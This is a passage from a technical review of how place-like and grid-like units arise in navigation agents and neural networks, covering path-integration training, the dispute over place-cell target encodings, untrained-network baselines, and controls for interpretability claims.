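The agent adds up the contributions of the two frames:

Q(s, a) = w · [ M_allo(position, compass action), M_ego(view, a) ]

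Q-learning updates the weights w. A fixed rule matches each turn or forward step with a compass action, based on the agent's heading. Shani and Dayan built both frames and the conversion between them into the agent, so their experiment shows what the combination can do but does not test whether an agent trained by reward would develop it.

Across 30 sets of mazes, the full agent found efficient routes soon after each change. An agent without the egocentric part took much longer and was more likely to get caught inside the barriers. It also avoided places where barriers had stood in earlier mazes.

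The value estimates show why the combination helped. In the full agent, the allocentric part formed a smooth slope towards the reward and was largely unaffected by the barriers. The egocentric part lowered the value of facing into a barrier and raised the value of following certain walls. When the maze changed, the slope had to move, but the response to barriers still applied.

Part of the advantage may come from how the researchers prepared the agent. Before training, they filled in its allocentric table using random movements in an empty room, and its egocentric table using random movements among barriers. It therefore started with some information about barriers that the agent without an egocentric part lacked. But access to egocentric views was not enough to produce the advantage, because an agent that used the views directly, without predicting later ones, did hardly better than the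 agent without an egocentric part.

The egocentric part still helped when Shani and Dayan scattered obstacles at random, but how much it helped depended on how much local structure the mazes shared. It helped less when the agent had a wider view, probably because fewer places then looked exactly alike.

The experiment also shows that spatial activity maps can make different representations look alike. Shani and Dayan plotted the successor representations of three views, one each of a barrier, a wall and a corner. The three were hard to tell apart on a map of the room, even with a separate map for each heading, but easy to distinguish when plotted as sets of likely future views.

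### Prediction as an additional objective

Prediction can also shape an agent's activity without directly supplying its values. *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (Fang and Stachenfeld, 2023) added a prediction task to a deep Q-learning agent. The agent searched for a hidden reward in an 8 × 8 room, which it saw from above. An encoder network compressed each image into a short code, often only ten numbers. One network computed Q-values from this code, and another predicted the next step's code from the current code and action. Errors from both networks trained the encoder.

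An encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same code. To prevent this, Fang and Stachenfeld added a term that pushes apart the codes of randomly chosen images. They compared the full agent with two others, one that had only this separating term and one that learned only from reward.

All three agents learned the task when the code was long enough, but the agent with prediction learned fastest and could learn with a shorter code. Its codes also best reflected the room's layout. With reward alone, the codes tended to expand the area around the goal, and more units stayed silent. The separating term alone spaced the codes evenly but did not capture the layout. The benefit of prediction disappeared as the researchers made the results of the agent's actions more random.

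Fang and Stachenfeld also varied how far ahead the agent had to predict. With a longer horizon, the network predicted a discounted sum of future codes, much as the successor representation sums future visits. They then froze the encoder, moved the goal and retrained the Q-value network. Agents with longer horizons learned the new goal faster. When they instead kept the goal in place and scrambled which cells connected to which, agents that predicted did worse than the agent with only the separating term. The successor representation likewise adapts easily to a new reward but not to new connections.

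The prediction network contained units with place fields, which were much rarer in the agent that learned only from reward. However, that agent never trained its prediction network, so the comparison does not show how many place-like units reward learning would produce in the layers it did train. The overhead image also revealed the agent's position at every step, so prediction did not require inferring it from a sequence of views.

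In *A model of egocentric to allocentric understanding in mammalian brains*, Uria and colleagues trained a network on first-person views. The network, called the spatial memory pipeline, stores visual memories and learns to predict which of them the next view will reactivate. It contains several recurrent networks, two of which receive information about the agent's movements. Visual information corrects their activity at a random 10% of steps, so between corrections the network has to track how movement changes the view. Unlike Simmons-Edler and colleagues' foraging agents, it does not learn from the agent's true position.

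After training, the network contained units resembling head-direction cells, place cells and two kinds of boundary cell, one allocentric and one egocentric. Predicting views can therefore produce allocentric units without any reward. The network's design also contributed, because a single recurrent network given all the movement information did not develop the full range of units.

Uria and colleagues then gave the network's activity to reinforcement-learning agents, which adapted quickly to unfamiliar surroundings. A reviewer for *eLife* pointed out that this does not show that the spatial tuning was responsible, since the agents may have used other information in the same activity. The reviewer suggested replacing each unit with an artificial one that had the same tuning to position or direction and nothing else. If the agents still performed as well, the tuning would be enough to explain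 their success.

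## Grid-like units in networks trained to track their own position

*Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) combined a separately trained network with an agent that learned from reward, as Uria and colleagues did. The agent's well-known grid-like units came from supervised learning rather than from reward. They formed in a part of the network for which the researchers supplied the correct output at every step.

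### Path integration with place and heading targets

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a network to keep track of a simulated rat wandering around an arena 2.2 metres square. The experiment involved no agent or reward. At each step, the network received the rat's forward speed and rate of turning. It received the true position and heading only at the start of each path, so it had to add up the movements after that.

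The network's correct outputs were the activities of 256 simulated place cells and 12 simulated head-direction cells. For a rat at position x, the target for place cell i was

cᵢ(x) = exp(−|x − μᵢ|² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−|x − μⱼ|² / 2σ²)

where μᵢ is the centre of the cell's field, chosen at random before training, and σ sets the field's width. The sum runs over all the place cells, so the targets always add up to 1. An LSTM with 128 units received the movement signals and fed a layer of 512 units, which fed the outputs. The researchers therefore specified place fields for the outputs but no activity pattern for the 512 units in between.

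After training, the network's average error at the end of a 15-second path was 16 centimetres, compared with 91 for an untrained network. To look for grid-like units, the researchers gave each of the 512 units a grid score. They compared the unit's activity map with shifted copies of itself, which for a triangular lattice gives a central peak surrounded by six others. Rotating this pattern by 60 or 120 degrees leaves it unchanged, while rotating it by 30, 90 or 150 degrees moves the outer peaks into the gaps. The score is the pattern's lowest correlation with the original after rotations of 60 and 120 degrees, minus its highest after rotations of 30, 90 and 150 degrees. If the correlations are 0.8 and 0.7 for the first two angles and −0.2, −0.3 and −0.1 for the other three, the score is 0.7 − (−0.1) = 0.8. A square lattice gets a low score because it looks the same after a 90-degree turn.

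By this measure, 129 of the 512 units (25%) were grid-like. Their scores were above 0.37, a threshold based on maps whose fields the researchers had moved to random places. Another 10% of the units were tuned to heading and 9% to borders. When the researchers retrained the network 100 times, an average of 23% of the units were grid-like.

Grid-like units appeared only when training used dropout, which silenced a random half of the 512 units at each step. In Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's agents, dropout also raised the number of place-like units in the guidance task.

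### Adding an agent that learns from reward

In the second experiment, Banino and colleagues built the same kind of network into an agent that searched for a hidden goal. The movement signals were noisy, and the network no longer received its true starting position. Instead, a vision network learned to estimate the place-cell and head-direction targets from the camera image, and passed its estimates to the position-tracking network at a random 5% of steps.

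A separate LSTM chose the actions and estimated value. It received the camera image, the last reward and action, the current activity of the layer with the grid-like units, and that layer's activity from the last time the agent had reached the goal.

Reward trained the network that chose the actions, while the path-integration and vision networks learned from their own position and heading targets. Reward could affect those two networks only by changing where the agent went, and so which experience they learned from. About 21% of the units in the layer were grid-like.

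In theory, comparing two grid codes can give the direction and distance to a goal. Suppose a corridor has cells numbered 0 to 9, and one group of units repeats its activity every 4 cells and another every 5. The groups then encode the remainders when the cell number is divided by 4 and by 5, which are 2 and 2 at the agent's position in cell 2, and 1 and 4 at a goal in cell 9. Subtracting the agent's remainders from the goal's gives 3 (since −1 is equivalent to 3 when the pattern repeats every 4 cells) and 2. The only move within the corridor that fits both is 7 cells forward. The calculation doesn't require the agent to have travelled between the two cells before, so it could support shortcuts.

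Banino and colleagues compared their agent with one that received the true place-cell and head-direction activities instead, and with a standard agent that received neither. The table gives average scores, with 10 points for each visit to the goal. After each visit, the agent restarted somewhere else, except in the shortcut maze, where it always restarted from the same point.

| Test | Agent with grid-like units | Agent with place cells | Standard agent | Professional game player |
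|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open arena | 289 | 238 | not given | not tested |
| Several rooms | 347 | 259 | 137 | 261 |
| Several rooms, with doors that open and close | 284 | 91 | 49 | 241 |
| Larger version with doors, longer trials | 367 | 176 | 219 | not tested |
| Shortcut maze with five doors | 124 | 61 | 60 | not tested |

The human player had only ten practice trials in each maze, whereas the agents trained for a billion steps. In another maze, the researchers kept the shortest corridor closed throughout training. When they opened it, the agent with grid-like units used it, while the others still took the longer route.

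The standard agent was never trained on position targets, so its low scores may be due as much to that lack of supervision as to the lack of a grid code. The agent with place cells is a fairer comparison, because it received its exact position and heading. Another agent contained the same path-integration network but received the network's place and heading outputs instead of the layer before them. It also did substantially worse, which suggests that the format of the information mattered, as it did for Walczak and colleagues' agents behind the wall.

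However, nearly four-fifths of the units in that layer were not grid-like, so these comparisons show the value of the layer as a whole. Silencing the most grid-like units lowered the score somewhat more than silencing other units. The agent used the layer's activity as a destination. When the researchers replaced the stored goal activity with activity from a random place, the agent went directly to that place and circled there, although there was no goal.

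### Localisation without place-cell targets

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units to output a simulated animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction. This set-up was simpler, with no agent and no simulated place cells. Training penalised errors, large weights and high activity.

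Some units developed regular lattices, usually rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in hexagonal and triangular ones. The rectangular lattices do not meet the usual definition of grid-like, and biological grid cells have triangular lattices even in square rooms. Cueva and Wei suggest that this difference may arise because laboratory rats have experienced other surroundings, whereas each network was trained in only one arena.

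The lattices appeared only when the researchers added noise to the units and penalised high activity. The researchers also set the speed to zero much of the time, so the network had to hold its position in memory despite the noise. Early in training, all the units resembled border cells, and the lattices formed later. Border cells also appear before grid cells in young rats.

Walls also helped the network stay accurate. The network had no sensor for them, but the animal's movements changed near a wall because the animal could not walk through it. The network used this change to correct its accumulated error and remained accurate on paths far longer than the 500 steps it had trained on.

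In both studies, grid-like units appeared to be a natural result of learning path integration, at least with some noise or dropout. Later work tested that idea with many more networks.

### How place-cell targets can produce a lattice

In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of network on the same sets of place-cell targets. With broad place fields, all three developed square lattices. When each target had a "surround", a ring of negative values around its positive centre, the patterns became irregular. When the researchers also prevented the units' activity from going below zero, the patterns became regular triangular lattices.

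One of the three networks had no recurrent memory and did no path integration. It received the place-cell activity directly and had to find a compact code for it, yet it developed the same lattices.

The theory attributes this to a problem that all three networks share. Each has a layer of units that must reproduce the place-cell targets through a single set of weights, using little activity. The activity patterns that do this best are the waves across the floor that are strongest in the targets, so the targets largely determine the units' patterns.

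For a place cell at distance d from the centre of its field, suppose that the target is

f(d) = exp(−d² / 2σ²) − b exp(−d² / 8σ²)

This is a peak of width σ minus a surround twice as wide, and b sets the depth of the surround. Apart from a constant factor, the strength of waves with frequency k in the targets is

S(k) = [ exp(−σ²k² / 2) − 4b exp(−2σ²k²) ]²

With no surround (b = 0), S is highest at k = 0, which corresponds to constant activity with no repeating pattern. S is also highest there when the surround is as deep as the peak is high (b = 1), because the surround covers four times the area and outweighs the peak. With b = ¼, the peak and surround cancel at k = 0, so S(0) is 0, and the strongest waves are about 6.5σ long, or about 78 centimetres if σ is 12 centimetres.

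Waves of this length can run in any direction. Two waves at right angles add up to a square lattice, and three waves 60 degrees apart add up to a triangular one. If each wave ranges from −1 to 1, the sum of two ranges from −2 to 2, but the sum of three ranges from −1.5 to 3. The triangular pattern therefore needs a smaller upward shift, relative to its height, to avoid negative activity. This helps explain why requiring activity to be zero or above favours the triangular pattern.

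### The dispute over target encodings

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) argued in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that the grids in such networks come from the targets and other settings, not from path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks in the same kind of arena, varying the type of network, the training method, the targets and the random starting weights. They counted a network as accurate if its position error was under 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8.

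Most of the networks learned path integration, but few passed the lenient test for grids. The researchers found no grid cells in networks trained to output x and y coordinates, polar coordinates or place fields without a surround. Lattices appeared when the target was a difference of softmaxes, which is one set of place-cell activities minus a second set with broader fields. Each set sums to 1 across the cells, so the difference sums to 0, much as the peak and surround cancel when b = ¼.

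Schaeffer and colleagues also found that earlier papers described a surround as deep as the peak, but the earlier papers' code used the difference of softmaxes. Networks trained on the published description did not develop grids. In a search of 1,086 networks with peaks and surrounds close to the favourable balance, only one did better than networks trained on the difference of softmaxes. Two others with the same settings as that one but different random starting weights did poorly.

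The spacing of the grids also depended on the target width the researchers chose, with wider targets giving wider spacing. Almost every network had a single spacing, whereas an animal has several groups of grid cells with different spacings. Real place cells have fields of various sizes, and several fields per cell. When the researchers gave the targets these properties, the networks were just as accurate but developed no grids.

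Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). They argued that these results agree with their theory, and that triangular lattices emerge robustly when the theory predicts them and are absent when it does not.

In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) replied that many networks that met the theory's conditions still had no grids. Preventing negative activity raised scores for square lattices more than for triangular ones, although the theory predicts that it should favour triangular ones. They also examined new code from the other group that produced square lattices from place fields without a surround. The code used an LSTM and 50% dropout, much as Banino and colleagues had. Reducing the dropout removed the lattices but did not make path integration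 less accurate.

Both sides therefore agree that the targets matter a great deal. They disagree about how reliably the theory predicts the outcome, and about whether grids can fairly be said to arise from path integration. On the second point, the evidence favours Schaeffer and colleagues, because learning to track position is neither sufficient nor necessary for a triangular lattice. Thousands of networks learned path integration without developing grids, and a network that did no path integration developed them.

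Both sides also have doubts about Banino and colleagues' grid-like units. Sorscher and colleagues found that the units scored no higher than maps of smoothed random noise. These maps have fairly evenly spaced peaks, and some happen to look roughly triangular. The 25% figure is therefore weak evidence of true lattices, but the navigation results don't depend on what we call the units.

### What path integration contributes

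Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review two decades of theory and reach a more favourable view of path integration. They do not consider the need for particular settings a fatal objection, since the brain could use those settings. They consider the surround a more serious problem, because ordinary peaks match real place cells better than peaks with a surround do.

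Their main argument for path integration concerns how grid cells within a group, called a module, relate to one another. The cells have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. If one cell is active and the animal moves 10 centimetres north, the cell whose lattice lies 10 centimetres further north should become active next. This rule holds everywhere in the room, so a network can learn it once. If the lattices were rotated relative to one another, which cell should become active next would depend on where the animal was.

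Networks that only have to encode position do not develop such modules. They may have triangular lattices, but these fall into two sets rotated 30 degrees from each other. Adding path integration to the task aligns the two sets. So path integration may explain why the lattices align, but it does not explain why they are triangular.

Producing grid-like units with multiple spacings seems to require a further condition. If each of N on-off units marks a separate place, they can mark only N places, but their combinations could distinguish up to 2ᴺ. Dorrell and Whittington argue that many training objectives don't favor combinations, because they keep rewarding a network for separating places that are already easy to tell apart. They know of only two models in which several aligned modules emerge as the best solution, and both use an objective that stops rewarding further separation once two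 places are distinct enough.

They conclude that grids emerge robustly in networks that have to track position, encode it well and keep activity low and non-negative, but that the exact set of conditions is still unclear. The thousands of networks without grids don't contradict this, since most of them lacked some further condition.

It is also unclear whether the grid-like units track position. The review describes standard recurrent networks in which units with striped activity maps add up the movements. These networks can track position without their grid-like units. In the brain, experimental evidence suggests that grid cells themselves are part of the mechanism. Dorrell and Whittington agreed to moderate their account of this evidence after reviewers for *eLife* objected that the review overstated it.

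### Other tasks and other mixtures of units

Changing the position-tracking task can change the units a network develops. In *Not So Griddy*, Redman, Acosta and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to track two agents moving through the same space. These networks had weaker grid-like tuning and stronger border-like tuning than networks that tracked one agent, and some of their units were tuned to the position of one agent relative to the other.

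An ordinary activity map would miss this last kind of tuning. If a unit is active whenever the second agent is 30 centimetres north of the first, the first agent could be almost anywhere in the room at the time, so a map of the unit's activity against the first agent's position would look nearly flat. Weaker grid-like tuning therefore does not mean that such a network has less spatial information.

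Place-like units can form without grid-like ones. In a model by Pettersen and colleagues (2025), described in *Decoding the Cognitive map*, a recurrent network receives a velocity signal and a signal that identifies which environment it is in. Training doesn't specify a place field for each output unit. Instead, a fixed procedure estimates position by averaging the centres of the output units' fields, giving more weight to the more active units:

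estimated position = Σ aᵢ cᵢ / Σ aᵢ

Here aᵢ is a unit's activity and cᵢ is its centre. The network learns to reduce the error in this estimate, and an added penalty constrains the solution. The output units became place-like, and border-like activity also appeared in the network.

The averaging procedure probably favours this result. If only two units are active, equally so, with centres at 1.0 and 1.2 metres along a wall, the estimate is 1.1 metres, which is accurate when the agent is between them. A grid-like unit is active at many places but would count towards only one centre, so it would often shift the estimate away from the agent's true position. The model avoids place-cell targets, but its method of estimating position still suits place-like units.

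In a model from May 2026, place-like and grid-like units form together in one recurrent network trained without position targets. The network predicts its next sensory observation from distorted earlier observations and from signals about its movements and turns. Each unit can only excite or only inhibit the others, as is broadly true of neurons. Both types appeared across 1,000 training configurations that varied the noise, the distortion, the rate at which memory decays and the random starting weights, though place-like units dominated in some.

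This model does not need the carefully balanced targets at the centre of the earlier dispute, but it still assumes that the network receives movement signals and that the restriction on excitation and inhibition applies to its units. Like Uria and colleagues' network, it learns from prediction instead of reward, so it cannot show whether an agent would develop grid-like units just by learning to reach a goal.

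## Spatial tuning in networks never trained to navigate

Most of the networks with grid-like units had learned to track position or to predict the next observation. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* (Luo, Mok and Love, 2024) instead examined networks trained only to recognise objects in photographs, and untrained networks with random weights. Both kinds contained many units that met the criteria for place, head-direction or border cells.

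### Object-recognition networks in a virtual laboratory

Luo and colleagues built a virtual laboratory and laid a 17 × 17 grid of locations over a square area inside it. At each location they took 24 first-person pictures, 15 degrees apart, for a total of 6,936 views. They fed each picture to their main network, a convolutional network called VGG-16, and recorded the network's activity. They repeated this with another convolutional network and with a vision transformer, which has fewer built-in assumptions about images. None of these networks has a memory or received any information about movement.

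The researchers then fitted linear decoders to predict location, heading and distance to the nearest wall. They trained each decoder on the views at a random sample of locations and tested it on the rest. One baseline made random predictions, and another always predicted the same value, such as the centre of the square. On this grid, always predicting the centre gives an average error of about 40% of the square's width.

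Decoders fitted on only 30% of the locations clearly beat both baselines on all three variables for every network, trained or untrained. Errors were higher for the untrained VGG-16 than for the trained one, but still low.

Luo and colleagues classified single units using criteria from earlier studies. A place field had to cover at least 10 pixels of the activity map and no more than half the area. A border unit had to be sufficiently more active near one of the walls than in the centre. They measured direction tuning by treating a unit's activity at each heading as a vector pointing in that direction and averaging the vectors, so a unit with no preference scores close to zero. Many units in both early and late layers met these criteria. Most were tuned to more than one variable, often to both place and direction. Layers with more units of a given type did not give clearly better decoding.

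Next, the researchers tested whether the decoders depended on these units. They removed the most strongly tuned units and fitted a new decoder to the rest. Removing even a large share made little difference to the errors, and removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoder increased the errors more, but decoding still worked after they removed a large share of them.

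Information about position is evidently spread across many units in these networks. The analysis is less informative about what the tuned units contribute, because each new decoder could compensate for the missing units, whereas a trained agent that loses some of its units has to act with the weights it already has.

### Why random weights are enough

Luo and colleagues expected decoding to work because views change continuously as an observer moves. This continuous change can also produce a place field. Suppose an agent in a corridor faces a painting one metre wide on the end wall. The painting fills a wider angle of the agent's view as the agent gets closer. The first unit's activity is this angle minus 15, and the second unit's is the angle minus 25. The third unit's activity is the first unit's minus twice the second's. Any negative result becomes zero.

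| Distance from the painting | Angle in degrees | First unit | Second unit | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 53 | 38 | 28 | 0 |
| 2 metres | 28 | 13 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 metres | 19 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 metres | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second unit is active mainly near the wall, like a border unit, and the third has a place field in the middle of the corridor. The corridor does not determine these numbers, and different ones would put the field elsewhere. If the agent turns around, the painting leaves its view and all three units become inactive. They are therefore tuned to heading as well as place, like many of the units in Luo and colleagues' networks.

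The same reasoning applies to larger networks. A small step usually changes the view only a little, and small changes in the input to a fixed transformation generally produce small changes in its output, so the activity of most units varies smoothly across the floor. Setting negative values to zero then leaves patches of activity. If different places look different, a linear decoder can combine many of these maps to approximate the agent's coordinates.

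The view also changes faster near a wall. Between 1 and 2 metres from the painting, the angle falls by 25 degrees, but between 3 and 4 metres it falls by only 5. Tanni, de Cothi and Barry (2022), in *State transitions in the statistically stable place cell population*, recorded place cells in rats in large enclosures and found that the population's activity changed across the floor at the same rate as the visual scene. Fields near the boundaries were small and numerous, while those in the interior were larger and more dispersed. One would expect this if views shape place fields, though it does not show that vision alone produces them.

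Luo and colleagues attribute the spatial units to the complexity of their networks, but the corridor example suggests that a few units may be enough if the views differ sufficiently. Neither of their baselines used the images, so the baselines don't show how much spatial information a linear decoder could have read directly from the pixels. In *Visual Place Cell Encoding* (2025), place-like tuning arises from grouping similar visual features, without any learning about how places connect.

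Random connections can also produce place fields in models of the hippocampus. *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay* describes simulated neurons with random, clustered connections and no earlier learning about the environment. The peak rate, size and spatial information of their place fields resembled those of rats on their first visit to a W-shaped track, though the distributions did not match exactly.

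Some other kinds of tuning are less common in random networks. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* searched random networks for units selective for any of 1,000 object classes and found them for only 39. Position may be unusually easy for a random network to reflect because it affects almost everything in the view.

### The reviewers' objections

The journal *eLife* published *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* with three reviews and a reply. The journal's editors judged the findings important but the direct evidence for the conclusion incomplete.

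One reviewer doubted that the units were comparable to cells in the brain. Only a small minority were tuned to place regardless of heading, whereas many hippocampal cells are. The fields in the published examples were weaker than those of place cells, and the criteria seemed less strict than common measures such as spatial information. The direction-tuned units also varied with position, which suggests that they responded to particular features of the room. When an experimenter moves a landmark, an animal's head-direction cells shift together, including those that prefer directions away from it. Units that each respond separately to the current view would not shift together.

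These differences are reasons not to equate the units with brain cells, but they matter less for research on artificial agents, which often uses lenient criteria too. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's rule is stricter about heading, because it requires the centre of a unit's field to stay almost still as the agent turns. The corridor's third unit would fail that test. Applying the same rule to Luo and colleagues' networks would show how many units with random weights count as place-like under a standard already used for agents.

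Another reviewer pointed out that the laboratory's walls had distinctive features, which might have made locations there unusually easy to tell apart. Many spatial cells in rodents also keep their tuning in the dark, when a network that depends on images would have no useful input.

Two of the three reviewers thought the evidence was too weak to support the claim that spatial cells are superfluous, while the third found it convincing. One of the two critics argued that it is unsurprising that a decoder can extract position from many weakly tuned units, and that doing so is not spatial cognition. A better test would be to have a network navigate and then damage its tuned units. Some evidence from animals does not rely on tuning alone, because researchers have manipulated spatial cells directly and observed the effects.

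Another objection was that fitting the decoder to true positions turns an object-recognition network into a spatial one. Luo and colleagues replied that linear decoding is standard in neuroscience and also worked on untrained networks. The second point does not settle the matter, because they had fitted the decoder to true positions there too. But they classified the units without the decoder, so the objection does not affect their finding that many units met the criteria.

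They replied mainly that they had never meant to model the brain. They offered the networks as a null hypothesis, which researchers should rule out before giving a cell type a special role. They planned further tests with blurred pictures and different environments. One reviewer welcomed the null hypothesis but said claims about the brain also require showing that real neurons do no better than the null model.

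The two critics have the stronger argument about the brain. Even a weaker conclusion makes artificial agents harder to interpret, because if a network with random weights can contain place-like units, finding such units in a trained agent does not show that navigation training produced them.

### Slowness, sparseness and movement

Most of the tuned units in Luo and colleagues' networks responded to a mix of place and direction. In *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007) obtained units that separated the two much more cleanly. Their networks learned from pictures, with a learning rule that uses neither reward nor position targets.

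Their method, slow feature analysis, looks for properties of the input that change slowly. If y(t) is a unit's output at time t, learning minimises

Δ = ⟨(dy/dt)²⟩, subject to ⟨y⟩ = 0 and ⟨y²⟩ = 1

where the angle brackets mean an average over time. The two conditions prevent the unit from simply staying constant. Each further unit must also be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A unit has to compute its output from a single picture, so it cannot become slow by averaging over the past.

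Franzius and colleagues applied this to a simulated rat with a 320-degree view, wandering at random around a rectangular room. Individual pixels change quickly as the rat moves, but its position and heading change more slowly, so slow outputs tend to vary with one or the other, depending on how the rat moves.

The researchers' mathematical analysis predicts this. In a square room, the slowest outputs are wave patterns for which

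Δ is proportional to l² + m² + 4v²n²

Here l and m are the numbers of half-waves across the room in each direction, and n is the number of full waves as the rat turns once on the spot. v is the ratio of the rat's turning speed, in full turns per second, to its walking speed, in room widths per second.

If v is 32, the rat turns a lot while covering little ground. The simplest pattern that depends on heading then scores 4 × 32² = 4,096, while the simplest one that depends only on position scores 1. If v is 0.08, the simplest heading pattern scores about 0.03, and heading patterns with up to six waves are slower than any pattern that depends on position. In the simulations, the outputs depended almost entirely on position when v was 32 and on heading when v was 0.08.

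These outputs resembled place or head-direction cells only after a final step recombined the waves into sparse units, which are inactive most of the time. Most of these units had a single place field or a single preferred direction. When the simulated rat instead kept its gaze on a slowly moving point on the wall, the units responded to the point it was looking at, regardless of the rat's position, like spatial-view cells in monkeys.

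Place-like units still formed with v at 0.6 and the head always within 90 degrees of the direction of movement. Head-direction units formed from the same movements only when the researchers reduced learning during fast turns. On a narrow track, where the rat rarely turned midway, most units had a field for only one direction of travel, as place cells often do on such tracks.

The model has no memory, so it cannot explain firing in the dark, and it works less well when several walls look alike. Its results still matter for comparing agents. How an agent moves depends on its training and on the actions it can take. If agents learn by linking successive moments, as in prediction, those that move differently could develop different units even if they need to represent the same things.

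### Controls for a claim about learning

A researcher who claims that learning to navigate produced a spatial representation has several simpler explanations to rule out.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| An untrained network of the same design, led along the same paths | The design and the views produce the tuning |
| A decoder fed the raw input | The network only passes on information it received |
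| Shuffled position labels | Limited data or a flexible decoder produces the score |
| Held-out places | The decoder has memorised particular places |
| The same limited decoder for every network | The decoder does the computation itself |

*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) reports that an untrained convolutional network with random weights was a strong baseline for decoding the state of video games. Trained and untrained networks have to be compared on the same paths, because different movements produce different views. Wijmans and colleagues matched the paths for their blind agents. If part of an agent was pretrained on photographs, as in Dwivedi and colleagues' study, the comparison network should include the same pretrained part.

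A network without memory cannot add information about position to its input, but it can make that information easier to read. In *Time Makes Space* (2024), the sensory inputs had an average spatial information of 0.29, while about 80% of the active units in the trained network scored above 5. Only about 10% of the units were active, so these made up about 8% of the network. The network had therefore concentrated spatial information in a few units. If an agent has recurrent memory, a decoder that estimates position from its inputs should receive the past inputs as well as the current one, since the agent can use both.

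*A framework for disentangling spatial and visual neural representations* (Morimoto, Fournier and Saleem, 2025) applied a similar idea to the visual cortex of mice. The mice ran through a virtual corridor in which the same landmarks appeared more than once, and on some runs the researchers swapped two landmarks or left one out. The researchers first used a statistical model to predict each neuron's activity from running speed and the neuron's visual input, then tested whether adding position improved the predictions on new data. It did for 76 of 367 neurons, although position accounted for only about 7% of the response the model could explain in those neurons. In simulations, the test wrongly detected a position signal in fewer than 1% of neurons without one, but it missed about half of the real ones. For some neurons in the mouse visual cortex, this result is evidence against Luo and colleagues'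 suggestion that apparent spatial signals in sensory areas might come from sensory processing alone.

Shuffling has to preserve the gradual changes in an agent's position. Shuffling the position labels one by one creates an unrealistically jumpy path, and a comparison with that path makes it too easy for a unit to appear spatially tuned. Researchers testing for spatial information avoid this by shifting the whole sequence in time.

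Some labels are easier to predict than others. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes decoders that predict whether, and from which direction, an agent playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban will later step onto each square. For the label "never", a baseline decoder scored 0.90 out of 1 and the best decoder of the agent's activity scored 0.98. For "up", the scores were 0 and 0.84, and this larger gap is much better evidence that the agent's activity contains relevant information.

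Testing a decoder on held-out locations is less demanding if their neighbours remain in the training data. When 30% of the locations on a grid are chosen at random for training, about 94% of the held-out locations away from the edge have at least one of their eight neighbours in the training set. Luo and colleagues' decoders could therefore succeed by interpolating between nearby views. Holding out a whole corner of the room would be a harder test.

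A linear decoder can overfit when it has more inputs than training examples. The last layer before the output in VGG-16 has 4,096 units, but training on 30% of the locations provides only about 2,080 views. A decoder with that many weights could probably fit even shuffled positions in its training data, so only its errors on new data are informative. Luo and colleagues also penalised large weights, and a fair comparison between networks requires the same penalty and number of units for each.

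Without an untrained network for comparison, a researcher can mistake spatial tuning that existed before training for something the agent learned. Suppose a researcher trains an agent with 50 units to stop 2.5 metres from the painting in the corridor. Afterwards, 12 units have place fields around that spot, and a decoder finds the agent's position to within 20 centimetres, compared with a metre for guessing. The researcher concludes that the agent has learned a map with extra detail near the goal. But an untrained copy led along the same path has 11 such units, and a decoder finds its position to within 25 centimetres. Training may then account for no more than one extra unit and 5 centimetres of accuracy, and even those differences could disappear with different random starting weights.

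## Whether agents use the spatial information found in them

An agent's activity can pass all of these controls while the agent ignores the information when it acts. For example, the network may contain information about position only because its input does and nothing in training removed it. Three claims about such information need different tests:

| Claim | Test | Result that would support it |
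|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Decoder or activity map | The trained network beats an untrained one |
| Behaviour depends on it | Disruption test | Damage to these units does more harm than equal damage elsewhere |
| It plays the role its name suggests | Edit with a predicted effect | The agent acts as if the edited information were true |

The small maze shows why the last two claims differ. Suppose an agent with compass actions has learned to go to (5,2) or (2,5), depending on which it is told to reach. Some of its units are active only at (2,2). If silencing them makes the agent take a wrong step there, its behaviour depends on them, but the units might encode the position or just trigger a particular step.

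To test whether the units encode position or only trigger a movement, a researcher could place the agent in the north-east corner, at (5,5), and replace its position code with the one for (2,2). If the units encode position, the agent should try to walk east into the wall when its goal is (5,2), and north into the wall when its goal is (2,5). Units that only trigger a step east would send it east in both cases.

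Wijmans and colleagues' memory transplant is indirect evidence that the donor agent used its stored layout, because it shows only that a second agent can benefit from that layout.

### Damaging units in navigation agents

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng added random noise to their trained agents' units, one unit at a time or all units of one type at once. They scaled the noise by the highest activity in the layer and measured how often the agent still reached its goal in 25 trials.

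In the guidance task with allocentric actions, noise in place-like units impaired performance the most, whether it affected one unit or all of them. In the aiming task, noise in any single unit was catastrophic. The egocentric vector units were crucial, but no more so than other types of unit.

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng suggest that the types have overlapping functions in aiming because they are all egocentric. That could explain why the types matter equally, but not why a single unit matters so much, since units with overlapping functions should compensate for one another. The size of the noise may partly explain the single unit's importance. A normally quiet unit received noise on the scale of the layer's strongest activity, which could send a large false signal to the outputs as well as hide a true one.

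The guidance result is better evidence that a particular type of unit matters, because noise on the same scale did more harm in place-like units than in others. It still does not show that the agent uses these units to locate itself. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng also note that the place-like units alone do not support the behaviour.

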